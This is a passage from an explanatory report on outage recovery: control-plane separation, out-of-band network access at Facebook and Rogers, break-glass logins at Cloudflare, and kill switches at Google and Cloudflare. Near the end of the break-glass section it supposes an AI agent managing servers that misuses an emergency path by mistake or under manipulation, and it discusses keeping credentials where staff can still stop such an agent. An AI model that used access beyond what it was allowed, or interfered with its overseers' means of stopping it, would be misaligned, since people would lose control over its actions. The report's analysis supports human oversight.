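Mauskop suspects that OpenAI's DNS servers also shared machines with the control plane, and that either the overload or the attempt to add API servers made them restart. The attempt to add servers can't explain the first failures, because it came after engineers identified the cause, when users were already affected. OpenAI's research clusters kept API servers on dedicated machines in 2021, which is some evidence against the theory, although the clusters behind ChatGPT may have been different. ahmet.im raises the possibility that OpenAI instead used its own DNS software, which did not keep serving old addresses.

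Render's experience is good evidence that separating the data plane from the control plane works. After 2022, Render moved its DNS servers to data-plane machines. In May 2024, a monitoring service overwhelmed several of its control planes at once, much as happened at OpenAI, but existing services kept running.

With the same protection, OpenAI's users might hardly have noticed the December outage. The monitoring service would still have overloaded the API servers and locked engineers out, but they would have had much longer to find a way in. That time would still have been limited, because nothing would replace failed machines and old addresses would stop working if programs moved. Engineers would also need to monitor the control plane itself. OpenAI's cached addresses gave it about 20 minutes of static stability, and the rollout continued for most of that time because the services looked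 healthy.

The separation matters more as clusters spread across clouds. OpenAI now connects GPU machines in Google's cloud to control planes that remain with its main cloud provider, according to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes*, a summary of a 2026 talk by OpenAI engineers. A fault in the link between the two clouds could cut the machines off from their control planes even if both clouds were working.

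Static stability protects whatever is already running, including a bad version. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change to a control plane that was meant mainly for low-priority work but also managed some models serving users. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that engineers quickly rolled the change back and that search errors lasted about 35 minutes. The control plane had evidently stayed usable enough for the rollback. But a data plane that can run without its control plane may still carry out faulty instructions from it, so OpenAI was also building a mechanism to block unintended large-scale changes.

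Static stability could prolong the harm from the hypothetical chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines. If the control plane failed after the new model was in place, the model servers would keep running it, and staff would have only the kill switch. If the flag service also failed, a statically stable gateway would keep the last setting it received, which would be "on".

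## Repair tools that run over the failed network

OpenAI's engineers could apparently still reach their machines without going through the overloaded API servers. When the network itself fails, engineers may be unable to connect remotely, because they normally log in to routers over the same cables that carry users' traffic. Routine work took down a whole network at Facebook in 2021 and at Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, in 2022, and both companies had to send people to the equipment.

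### How Facebook disconnected itself

Facebook's backbone is the private fibre-optic network that links its buildings. According to Facebook's engineering account of the outage, large data centres store data and do the heavy computing, while smaller facilities connect the backbone to the public internet. A request from someone's phone goes to the nearest of these smaller facilities and then over the backbone to a data centre.

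On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to assess how much capacity was available on Facebook's backbone, and it took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. Facebook's account does not include the command itself, but the title of a talk by a Meta engineer, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), suggests that it drained all the routers at once. Draining a router means moving traffic off it, which is harmless as long as other routers can take the traffic.

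The backbone failure then spread to DNS through BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol. The internet consists of separately run networks, and traffic can reach a network only if the others know a route to it. Each network uses BGP to announce the blocks of addresses, called prefixes, that it can deliver to. If it withdraws an announcement, routers elsewhere delete the route and can no longer send traffic to the machines at those addresses, even if the machines are working.

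Facebook's DNS servers, which supply the addresses for names such as facebook.com, were in the small facilities. Each server withdrew its BGP announcement whenever it could not reach the data centres. This is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because users' requests then go to the next closest facility, as ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021) explains. When the whole backbone went down, every DNS server failed this check and withdrew its announcement.

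Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, describe what Cloudflare saw from outside. Facebook sent out a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and by 15:58 the routes to its DNS servers were gone. Some other Facebook addresses still had routes, but they were of little use without DNS. Apps and users kept retrying, so DNS resolvers around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual. The name facebook.com worked again at 21:20, about five and a half hours after it stopped.

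Some of the tools that engineers needed for the repair might have kept working if Facebook's DNS servers had stayed reachable. Facebook's services would still have failed, because the data centres behind them were cut off.

### What the engineers had lost

The engineers' normal remote access depended on the data centres' networks and failed with them. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they used to investigate and fix outages.

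Facebook also had an out-of-band network, but it was down too. Neither the company's account nor the abstract of Richard's talk explains why. Others have offered explanations, some of which go beyond the evidence. Nussbacher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, asked fellow network operators whether the loss of DNS had broken the out-of-band access. Another operator guessed that the out-of-band network covered only a few outward-facing routers in each data centre. ThousandEyes writes that Facebook did not seem to have any out-of-band access, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement. Sinn, in *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, states that the network was already out of service when the change happened, but Facebook said only that it was down when engineers needed it.

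The remedy depends on why the out-of-band network failed. If it was already broken, Facebook needed to monitor it better and hold back risky changes until it worked. If it relied on the backbone or on DNS, it could have passed every check that morning and still failed, so Facebook needed to redesign it. If it reached too few routers, Facebook needed to extend it.

Facebook had no remote access, so it sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone. Facebook considers slower repairs worth accepting for better everyday security.

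A New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, adds details from employees and internal memos. Some employees' badges would not open office buildings, and security engineers could not get to server areas. A small team went to a data centre in Santa Clara, California, to try a "manual reset". Workplace, the company's internal messaging platform, was also down, so some employees turned to Zoom and Discord. Facebook did not mention badges in its own account, and it is unclear whether the badge failures delayed anyone working on the repair.

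Physical security caused the engineers trouble, but they did not need a saw or grinder to get in. HotHardware's *Was Facebook's Outage Really An Accident, A Hack Or Sabotage?* repeats the popular rumour that they used an angle grinder, along with the newspaper's correction. By the next day, a message to network operators mentioned a fire axe instead, and Bakker (2021) replied with the correction in *Disaster Recovery Process*. Facebook (2021) attributed the outage to its own faulty configuration change and ruled out malicious activity, although some of HotHardware's writers suspected sabotage.

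### Bringing the data centres back

After restoring the backbone, engineers increased the load gradually because a surge of users could crash the services again. Power use had also dropped by tens of megawatts in individual data centres, and Facebook feared that a sudden return to normal could damage anything from electrical systems to caches. There were no further system-wide failures.

Facebook credits its "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, with helping it recover from the outage. Meta (2023), as the company renamed itself shortly afterwards, traces the drills to October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy came within 30 miles of one of its data centres. It had only three major ones at the time. The company then added enough spare capacity for the remaining regions to take over if one failed, and used the drills to check that they could.

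It is less clear whether these early drills cut the power. Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014) quotes the head of engineering saying that "basically we turned off" tens of megawatts for a day. But Meta says that before the winter of 2022 it had only disconnected regions and had never shut down a fully functioning one. The speaker may have used "turned off" loosely, or the test may have covered a single building, whereas a full-scale region now has five or six.

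The drills had given engineers practice in moving work away from one place and bringing it back, and so had real failures. *Maelstrom* (Colyer, 2018), a summary of a paper about Facebook's system for moving traffic, mentions cable cuts that removed 85% of one data centre's backbone capacity. Engineers could send its traffic elsewhere because the other data centres were still connected.

Before October 2021, Facebook had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone. Its "storm" drills prepared engineers well for the restart, which resembled the end of an ordinary drill on a larger scale. Engineers who disconnect one region presumably keep their own network, DNS and tools, so the drills were poor preparation for the lockout.

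Meta has since made the drills harsher. It has disconnected two regions at once, and Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting power to large regions without preparation, including regions that run AI workloads. Meta also built a recovery kit for restarting the control plane when the control plane's own programs are down. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident in which engineers used separate recovery tools after a faulty scheduler stopped a program it depended on, which blocked the normal rollback. After the 2021 outage, Facebook said it would look for ways to simulate the loss of the backbone, but none of these later accounts describes such a drill.

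### The Rogers outage of July 2022

The best account of the Rogers outage is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. The published version has many redactions, but it describes the lockout in more detail than Facebook gave about its own.

Rogers' mobile and fixed-line services shared one core network. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff tidying up router configurations deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect customers' networks to the core. The deletion let the internet's full list of BGP routes into Rogers' internal routing system. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, and they crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers took about 26 hours to restore it fully.

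The change was the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that Rogers had initially rated high risk. Its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating after earlier phases succeeded, so by the sixth phase the rating was "low" and the change did not need a laboratory test.

Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment during faults, but it ran through the core network that had failed. The network operations centre, where staff monitor and repair the network, had no backup connection from another company, so remote employees could not connect and technicians had to travel to the routers. Staff reached the operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the outage began.

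Rogers staff also had trouble talking to one another, because most of them used Rogers for mobile and internet service. The company had only a few SIM cards from other carriers and sent more to its remote sites after almost five hours. Facebook's staff could switch to other companies' messaging services, but many Rogers employees had no connection over which to use one.

Rogers engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not read the failed routers' error logs at first. The company had also made several changes that night, so it was hard to decide which one to roll back. Technicians concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them. The first large group of customers had service again about two hours after the diagnosis. OpenAI's engineers identified the cause of their outage within minutes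 but could not act on it. A recovery path has to let engineers read logs as well as send commands, or they may not know what to undo.

Some of the delay had little to do with equipment. Rogers' chief technology officer contacted his counterparts at Bell and Telus, two rival carriers, 1 hour and 17 minutes into the outage. Both companies run networks that deliver 911 calls, yet Rogers did not formally notify the 911 network providers until almost four hours in. Rogers said this was because its operations centre had no connectivity. Xona Partners responds that the notice could have been sent from elsewhere, and that Rogers either had no proper plan for sending it or did not follow the plan.

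The 911 failures also show how a partial fault can keep an automatic fallback from starting. Many phones can make an emergency call through another carrier when their own network disappears. Rogers' core network had failed, but its radio masts were still transmitting, so customers' phones did not automatically switch to another network. A recovery path that activates only when the main network stops transmitting entirely could fail in the same way.

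Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on the routers involved. As Sinn describes it for Juniper routers, an engineer applies a change provisionally and must confirm it within a set time. If the change has cut the engineer off, no confirmation arrives and the router restores its previous configuration. This kind of rollback needs neither a network nor a login, so it passes the overlap test for faults that disable both. It can fail if the damage appears only after the engineer has confirmed the change, which Sinn considers a real problem on large backbones. Xona Partners are unsure whether it would have helped with Rogers' distribution routers. The core began to fail within two minutes, so a ten-minute timer might well have undone the deletion, but engineers might still have had to recover the crashed core routers.

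### What Rogers changed and what Canada required

Rogers built a separate management network with its own routers and bought connections from other companies for its operations centre and other important sites. It gave everyone on its incident and crisis teams SIM cards from other carriers. Xona Partners judge the measures satisfactory overall but want more realistic drills. The drills Rogers held before the outage had not revealed that staff lacked backup phones or that the operations centre lacked a second connection.

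Rogers also planned to spend $261 million on a separate core for its mobile service, which should stop one fault from taking down both mobile and fixed-line services. Engineers would still need the management network to reach a failed core.

Officials responded largely by imposing reporting duties. At the federal industry department's request, 12 carriers signed a non-binding agreement in September 2022 to help one another in major outages, including by carrying one another's emergency calls. The CRTC required Rogers to respond to the review, and in *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, Morin (2024) gave the company a year to report whether its measures still worked and how far it had separated the two cores. An interim rule had required carriers to notify the CRTC of major outages since 2023, and CRTC (2025) set the final requirements. According to the CRTC's summary, carriers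 must notify it and other authorities of a major outage within two hours and file a full report within 30 days. CJME reports that they must tell the local emergency call centres within half an hour if an outage affects 911.

Under these rules, the authorities learn of an outage sooner, but engineers do not get another way to reach a router. The CRTC began consulting on rules for resilient networks in September 2025 and had not finished by August 2026, when the Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Measures to improve telecom resiliency and reliability* (2026) argued for rules that set outcomes rather than methods. That flexibility is reasonable for networks that differ a great deal, but Rogers' management network would have looked like a separate path to anyone who did not check what it ran on.

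### What "separate" has to mean

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company puts a mobile modem in its data centre and connects it to the routers' console ports. These sockets let an engineer send commands directly to a router, even when it is passing no traffic. If the company's network fails, an engineer at home should be able to connect to the modem and undo the change. The two outages exposed several things that this depends on.

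The modem's connection has to use different cables and a different carrier from the company's own network. Choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee this. The Rogers outage also disconnected customers of Fido and Chatr, which are Rogers brands, and affected independent internet providers that relied on Rogers' lines. The company therefore has to ask its backup supplier whose network the service runs on, and check the engineer's home connection in the same way.

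The modem also needs an address that belongs to the backup carrier. For Nussbacher, "out-of-band" includes independence from the company's own prefixes. If the modem used one of the company's addresses, a mistaken BGP withdrawal could make it unreachable even though its cable and carrier were working.

The engineer must be able to connect without the company's DNS, so she needs the modem's numeric address on paper or on her laptop rather than on an internal web page. Her repair tools must also work with numeric addresses, or she needs simpler tools that do.

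An engineer also has to log in to the modem or the router, and she can't if either one checks her password with a central server on the failed network. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that Facebook's employees could not use the company's security login during the outage.

The engineer making the repair may also need a colleague to tell her what changed that night or to approve the fix. The company should hand out phones or SIM cards from another carrier in advance, along with a printed list of numbers and an agreed place to meet or call. Rogers had to deliver such SIM cards by hand during its outage, when the recipients were hardest to reach.

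If the modem is broken, somebody has to go to the router. That person must live or work nearby, be able to open the doors while the company's network is down, and have the permission and equipment to change the router. Xona Partners say that best practice is to have people near any critical remote site. Physical access is a good last resort for one building, but it is slow if the same change has disabled routers in fifty buildings.

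Two networks that pass all these checks can still fail together if engineers change both at once. Xona Partners note that Rogers' plan for two cores protects customers only if a faulty upgrade does not reach both cores at the same time. The chatbot company should likewise avoid updating the modem and the routers on the same night with the same automated tool.

The backup path also has to work when the main network fails. Sinn says that companies often build out-of-band networks from old equipment and pay less attention to their faults. He recommends testing the path regularly and blocking changes to any device whose backup path is not working. This rule could have stopped Facebook's maintenance command on 4 October 2021 if the out-of-band network was already broken. If that network failed only because the backbone or DNS did, it would have passed the test and the command would have gone ahead.

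## Emergency access that needs the failed login system

An engineer who reaches a broken machine over a backup network still has to log in to it. Companies put strict login checks in front of their repair tools because anyone who controls the tools can change almost everything else. These checks often run on the same production systems as the company's other software, so one outage can disable both. On 18 November 2025, a fault in the network that carries traffic for Cloudflare's customers also broke the products that its staff and customers used to log in.

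### What an engineer needs before making a change

Before making an emergency change, an engineer usually has to prove who she is, get permission for the change and hold a valid session. A risky change may also need a colleague's approval.

Companies often authenticate people, or verify their identity, through single sign-on, a central login service for all their tools. If it fails, new logins to every tool fail too. AI developers also have central authentication services. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage in which maintenance disabled both read-only copies of a database. The service that used the database authenticates OpenAI's users, as well as its internal services to one another. At the peak, 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI does not mention whether its staff also lost access.

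Authorization, which decides what each caller may do, is a separate step and can fail by itself. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 12 September 2025 that began with a bug in its dashboard, the website where customers change their settings. The bug flooded a service used for authorization with requests and overloaded it. Cloudflare then could not authorize requests to its API, the interface through which programs change settings, and returned errors instead.

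Someone who is already logged in may keep access after the login service fails, but only until their session expires. An engineer just woken by an alert may not have a session at all.

An approval needs a second person who can log in and a tool that records the decision. Many companies use their code-review system for this, which may also be down. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues) suggests letting a colleague approve a dangerous action directly. This avoids the dependency on code review without letting one person act alone.

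### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a customer's website comes from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it should use. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. The bad file exceeded that limit and crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's core proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic. For a while the database produced good and bad files at random, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which does not run on Cloudflare's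 own systems, happened to go down too.

The crash spread to the logins through Access and Workers KV, two other products that needed the core proxy. Access checks people's identity before letting them into a company's internal tools. Workers KV is a data store that many Cloudflare products use, including Access. The dashboard's login page also used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile no longer loaded.

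| Time (UTC) | Repair | Logins |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic | Most new Access logins begin to fail |
| 11:30 | | Customers without a session cannot log in to the dashboard |
| 13:05 | Engineers bypass the faulty proxy for Workers KV and Access | Access begins to recover, and the dashboard follows at 13:10 |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger | |
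| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network | |
| 14:40–15:30 | | A backlog of login attempts overloads the dashboard |
| 17:06 | All services work again | |

Customers who already had a session, or an API token for their programs, could still change their settings. The older version of the proxy didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with a rule to block bots were turning away real visitors. Switching off the rule would have stopped this, but customers without a session or token couldn't log in to do it.

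Cloudflare's staff were in a similar position because the company protects its internal tools with its own security products. Existing Access sessions kept working, but it is unclear how many engineers had one when the outage began at 3:28 a.m. in California, where the company has its headquarters. Some of those sessions would also have expired during the outage. If sessions last eight hours and people log in at evenly spread times, about a fifth of them expire in the 97 minutes between 11:28 and 13:05 UTC.

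The engineers restored logins by making Workers KV and Access use the older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but did less damage. Most people could log in again about 85 minutes before the engineers finished the main repair. Someone must have made this change while logins were failing, perhaps through an open session or the break-glass access that Cloudflare had at the time.

Prince did not mention that staff were locked out in his account from the day of the outage. A month later, Cloudflare wrote that its security systems had kept staff from tools they needed, both in this outage and in a shorter one on 5 December, and that this had slowed the repairs, but it did not say by how much. Engineers took 129 minutes to become confident of the cause and another 53 to deploy the good file everywhere, so diagnosis was probably the larger problem. But the lockout may have slowed the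 diagnosis too, since engineers also have to log in to read logs and measurements.

### The same lockout five months earlier

Cloudflare had experienced many of the same problems before. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, describe a failure of Workers KV that lasted almost two and a half hours. Workers KV's central store relied partly on another company's cloud, which had an outage.

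Customers had three seemingly independent ways to log in to the dashboard, but all of them depended on Workers KV and stopped working in a common-cause failure. The password page needed Turnstile, which needed Workers KV. Google sign-in needed Workers KV directly. Single sign-on needed Access, which kept its rules and users' identities in Workers KV.

Companies install Cloudflare's WARP program on employees' devices to send their traffic through Cloudflare's network. WARP has an emergency override that disconnects it, but the override also depended on Workers KV and did not work during the outage.

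Programs could still use Cloudflare's API, and Access still accepted service tokens, which are credentials for programs. Neither required Access to look up a person's identity. Access refused everyone whose login needed that lookup, because Cloudflare designed it to "fail closed". This is sensible for a login system, since an attacker could otherwise get in by breaking the lookup, but it means staff need another way to log in that doesn't use the lookup.

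After June, Cloudflare worked on making Workers KV independent of any single storage provider. In November, Workers KV failed because the proxy in front of it had crashed, a failure that better storage could not have prevented.

### Backup access for 18 services

Cloudflare then looked for such dependencies across the company, auditing the tools its staff need to monitor, debug and change production systems. It says its earlier break-glass access was restricted to "a handful of people" and reached only some of the tools. Staff then built backup authorization paths for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies, which are intermediate machines that relay an engineer's commands.

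Small teams at Cloudflare practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff took part in a drill across the engineering organisation. The company also uses automation to keep the backup paths working.

This is a serious reform, and the drill is better evidence than a written plan. But Cloudflare does not say how long anyone took to get in, how many people failed, or whether the organisers turned off the normal login. If they left it on, a backup path that still needed Access could have passed without anyone noticing. Cloudflare also does not explain what the 18 paths themselves depend on, such as DNS or the company's own network, or how many people may now use them. It had promised to help customers who were locked out, but it reports no change to the dashboard's login page in its account of the finished work.

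Real outages have not settled these questions. In August 2026, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems included no outage after the reform. Cloudflare (2026) reported dashboard and API errors on 26 November 2026, which lasted 2 hours and 13 minutes according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026). Another Cloudflare notice (2026) reports similar errors on 1 December. Neither notice gives a cause or mentions the backup paths, so they are not evidence that the reform failed.

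An outage in February 2026 shows how a working login can help customers recover. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe how a change withdrew the internet routes for about 1,100 address blocks, which belonged to some of the customers who bring their own addresses to Cloudflare. The incident lasted more than six hours. But the dashboard still worked, and Cloudflare says some customers used it to announce their addresses again without waiting for its engineers.

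### Designing break-glass access

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) collects advice from Google's engineers, including the chapter by Barrett and colleagues. Its basic principle for emergency access is that the backup must not rely on the systems the normal login depends on, but must be equally strict about who gets in. Google accepts that such a backup may be less convenient or have fewer features.

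Emergency credentials cannot depend on single sign-on, because single sign-on may be what has failed. Google Cloud advises creating two to five emergency accounts that bypass it. A lost password could make a single account useless, but each extra account gives attackers another powerful target. Every account should have at least two hardware keys, which are small devices a person must have with them to log in. Google Cloud recommends storing credentials in physical locations such as office vaults rather than in a password manager, with copies in several places and the passwords kept apart from the keys. The people who need the credentials must be able to open the vault during an outage. Access during an outage was also a problem with BitLocker keys in July 2024.

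**Expiry.** Security teams like credentials that expire quickly, because a stolen one soon becomes useless. In a long outage, Google calls them a "time bomb". Suppose that staff renew their emergency credentials every R hours and that each credential lasts L hours. An outage that starts just before a renewal leaves them with only L − R hours. To outlast an outage of T hours, they need

L ≥ R + T

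If a credential is renewed weekly and an outage lasts about 26 hours, as the one at Rogers did, the credential's lifetime L must be at least 168 + 26 = 194 hours, or just over eight days. A credential that lasts a day and is renewed daily could expire just as an outage begins, so it doesn't guarantee access during one.

Each session opened with the credential can be much shorter than the credential's lifetime. A company could store a key that works for months but limit each session to an hour, provided that the engineer can open another without the failed login system.

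**Permissions.** Google Cloud gives its emergency accounts full administrative power so they can undo any misconfiguration. Barrett and colleagues prefer tools that each perform one small action, such as restoring a particular file, because a mistake or theft then does less damage. For faults these tools don't cover, they suggest a closely monitored proxy that connects only to the relevant machines and may require a colleague to approve each command. A company can use both approaches, with narrow tools for the likely repairs and a full-power account in case those tools fail.

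Google has "panic rooms", secure rooms with a backup connection to its production systems. Barrett and colleagues would allow break-glass access that bypasses the usual network checks only from these rooms, where locks and guards partly replace the missing checks. The doors to these rooms must therefore open even when the login system is down. During Facebook's 2021 outage, employees had trouble with their badges.

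Google Cloud recommends an alert for every use of an emergency account, including failed logins, because any use outside an emergency is suspicious. Alerts and logs also depend on systems that can fail. During Cloudflare's June outage, some engineers' server sessions continued, but the logging system failed to save their commands. Emergency access therefore needs a separate place to write its log, or an intruder could use it unrecorded during an outage.

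Oracle's A-Team, a group of engineers at the software company, describes a break-glass key that two people must unlock together, each with a separate password. In their design, if the break-glass service itself fails, the two people meet and open a backup copy of the encrypted key store. Requiring two people prevents one person from misusing the key alone, but one unreachable person can block the repair.

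Google warns that break-glass tools may fail because of people rather than technology, since engineers under stress may not remember a procedure they last used a year ago. It recommends setting a maximum time between exercises and keeping emergency work as similar as possible to normal work. For example, Google's engineers already used Chrome for remote access, so the company added an emergency mode to its Chrome extensions.

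Google's *Emergency Response* describes a case in which these preparations helped. A configuration change made nearly all of Google's public services and many internal tools crash repeatedly. Some engineers thought the office network had failed and went to the panic rooms. The backup tools worked, although engineers needed more practice with them. But the engineer who had released the change happened to notice colleagues complaining about their access and rolled the change back within five minutes. Google credits the quick rollback partly to luck, so the incident is only modest evidence that engineers in the panic rooms could have ended the outage by themselves.

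### The risks of another way in

An attack on Cloudflare shows why security teams dislike rarely used credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, describe how an attacker, probably working for a government, entered the company's internal wiki and bug database with credentials stolen a month earlier from Okta, a login provider. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of stolen credentials but missed four because staff wrongly believed they were unused. Emergency credentials are also easy to forget because nobody normally uses them.

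The intruder looked for ways to get further in, searching the wiki for "remote access", opening tickets about bypassing login checks, and downloading code related to backups, identity and remote access. The intruder also tried and failed to reach a console server, a machine that gives engineers direct access to equipment, in a Brazilian data centre that was not yet in use. Prince and colleagues credit hardware keys, firewall rules and access controls with limiting the damage. Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 credentials and all the equipment in the data centre. Out-of-band paths like those Facebook and Rogers needed are very attractive to attackers.

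Honest employees can cause harm through an emergency process too. In May 2021, an engineer at Salesforce, a business software company, used the process for emergency fixes to change the company's DNS configuration worldwide. According to iTnews' *Failed DNS server restarts caused Salesforce outage*, the change was preparation for planned maintenance. DNS servers then failed to restart, and Salesforce's services went down around the world. Salesforce said there was no emergency and the engineer had avoided the normal review, and it took disciplinary action.

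Surfing Complexity's *Subverting the process* (2021) objects that Salesforce did not explain why the engineer chose that route. If the normal process was too slow for the work, punishing one person would not stop others from doing the same. Google has its teams review recent break-glass uses together, in part to find out which normal tools are missing. That seems more useful than punishment because it can catch both misuse and a bad process.

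An AI agent that manages servers could also use an emergency path, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. There seems to be no public report of this, so the argument rests on what is known about ordinary automation. Barrett and colleagues point out that one bug in a program with full administrative access to every web server can take them all down, and that anyone who steals the program's credentials controls them all. An agent with the same access carries the same risks, and it may also choose actions its developers did not foresee.

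Keeping emergency credentials offline helps protect them from an agent, which can't open a physical vault or plug in a hardware key. Emergency scripts and stored tokens give less protection if the agent can read them. Google Cloud advises against using software to change the passwords of emergency accounts, because the software would itself need full administrative power. By the same reasoning, an agent that manages staff accounts should not be able to change the emergency accounts or their alarms, particularly if staff might need those accounts to stop the agent.

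### When wider access is worth the risk

After its outage, Facebook accepted slower repairs for the sake of everyday security. It hoped such outages would be rare, and promised more testing and drills rather than easier access. Cloudflare also thinks strict controls are right for a security company, but after its own outage it gave more people a way to bypass those controls when they fail.

The choice can be written as a rough comparison. Let n be the number of lockouts per year, h the hours that wider access saves in each, and c the cost of an hour's delay. Let q be the extra yearly chance that somebody seriously misuses the wider access, and M the cost of that misuse. Wider access is worth having if

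n × h × c > q × M

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has two lockouts a year, saves one hour in each, and values each hour at $3 million. The left side is then $6 million. If a serious break-in would cost $600 million, wider access is worthwhile only when it adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of one. Companies can estimate n from their own records, but q is mostly guesswork, and neither Facebook nor Cloudflare has published an estimate of it.

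Cloudflare's record supports its decision. Login failures or security controls hindered repairs or customers' own changes in June, November and December 2025, which is too often to treat as a freak event. Its old access also depended on a few people, any of whom might be asleep or unable to reach the right tool. Facebook's argument is stronger for a company that has had one lockout in many years, or whose emergency path would open private data or encryption keys. An intruder who used that path could copy data that the company could never take back, which is a more lasting harm than an outage.

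Drills with the normal login turned off would also help determine how many people should have emergency access. If a handful of trained people can get in within ten minutes at any hour, giving access to 200 more adds risk for little gain. If they take two hours, wider access looks much better. Frequent false alarms or unexplained uses of the emergency accounts would be a reason to restrict access again.

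A company can make this choice separately for each action. The hypothetical chatbot company could let all its on-call engineers switch off the chatbot through an emergency tool that does nothing else. An intruder who stole that access could cause an outage, which would hurt customers who rely on the service, but could not copy the model or replace it with a harmful one. The company could limit copying and replacing the model to a few people, who would need hardware keys and access to a locked room, and accept that restoring the old model would take longer than stopping the new one.

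## Kill switches that are themselves configuration changes

An emergency tool that can only switch off the chatbot still has to send it an instruction. When an on-call engineer presses the switch, the flag service stores the new value and distributes it to every gateway. Each gateway keeps the value in memory, then reads it and acts on it when the next user sends a message.

A kill switch is therefore a configuration change, and it can fail like any other. The new value may arrive late, never arrive, or trigger a bug in code that has rarely run. In 2025, Google had trouble with distribution, Cloudflare with the code that acted on the switch, and LaunchDarkly with the flag service itself.

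### Google's red button

Google Cloud's Service Control system checks whether each API request has permission and is within its quota. Every region has its own copy and its own database, but Google copies quota policies between regions almost instantly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report on Service Control's worldwide failure on 12 June 2025.

Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new kind of quota check. Engineers released the code region by region, but this did not expose the fault because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy triggered it, and none did during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

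Google had shipped the check with a "red button", a kill switch for that part of the code. Its reliability engineers recommend a red button for every service dependency, and they use the term broadly. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues give the example of an engineer who narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a change could spread from it.

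In the June 2025 incident, Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the incident began, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes of the start. The bad policy had spread in seconds, but rolling out the button took until about half an hour after the diagnosis. Google did not explain why preparing the button took some 15 minutes. Congdon (2025), an engineer who analysed the report, suspects that the team relied on the button for safety and perhaps expected it to work faster.

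A feature flag would have given more protection than the red button, which could disable the check only after it was live everywhere. Google normally ships a flagged feature turned off and then enables it gradually, starting with internal projects. Google said a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, and promised to require flags, off by default, for all changes to critical programs. Congdon concludes that kill switches are "necessary but not sufficient".

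The button stopped the crashes, and the smaller regions began to recover first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many Service Control tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from, so the region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. The tasks lacked randomized exponential backoff, in which a program that gets no reply waits longer before each new attempt, say 1 second, then 2, then 4, plus a random delay that keeps thousands of tasks from retrying at the same time. Engineers therefore had to limit how many tasks could start at once and send some traffic to other databases. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Google, found the outage mostly resolved by 20:40 UTC, more than two hours after the button's rollout.

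Customers heard nothing from Google for about the first hour because the outage also took down its status page. Some ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. They would have struggled to tell whether to roll back their own latest change or wait for Google.

### Cloudflare's switch and the "execute" rule

A kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a framework for building websites, engineers were increasing how much of each request the company's firewall could hold in memory for inspection, from 128 KB to 1 MB. They released this change in stages. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then, so they turned it off with a kill switch, which reached every server within seconds.

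The firewall evaluates a list of rules for each request. Most rules have a simple action, such as blocking or logging the request, but an "execute" rule runs another list of rules, in this case the test rules. Engineers followed the written procedure for the kill switch. They had used the switch on misbehaving rules several times before, but never on an "execute" rule.

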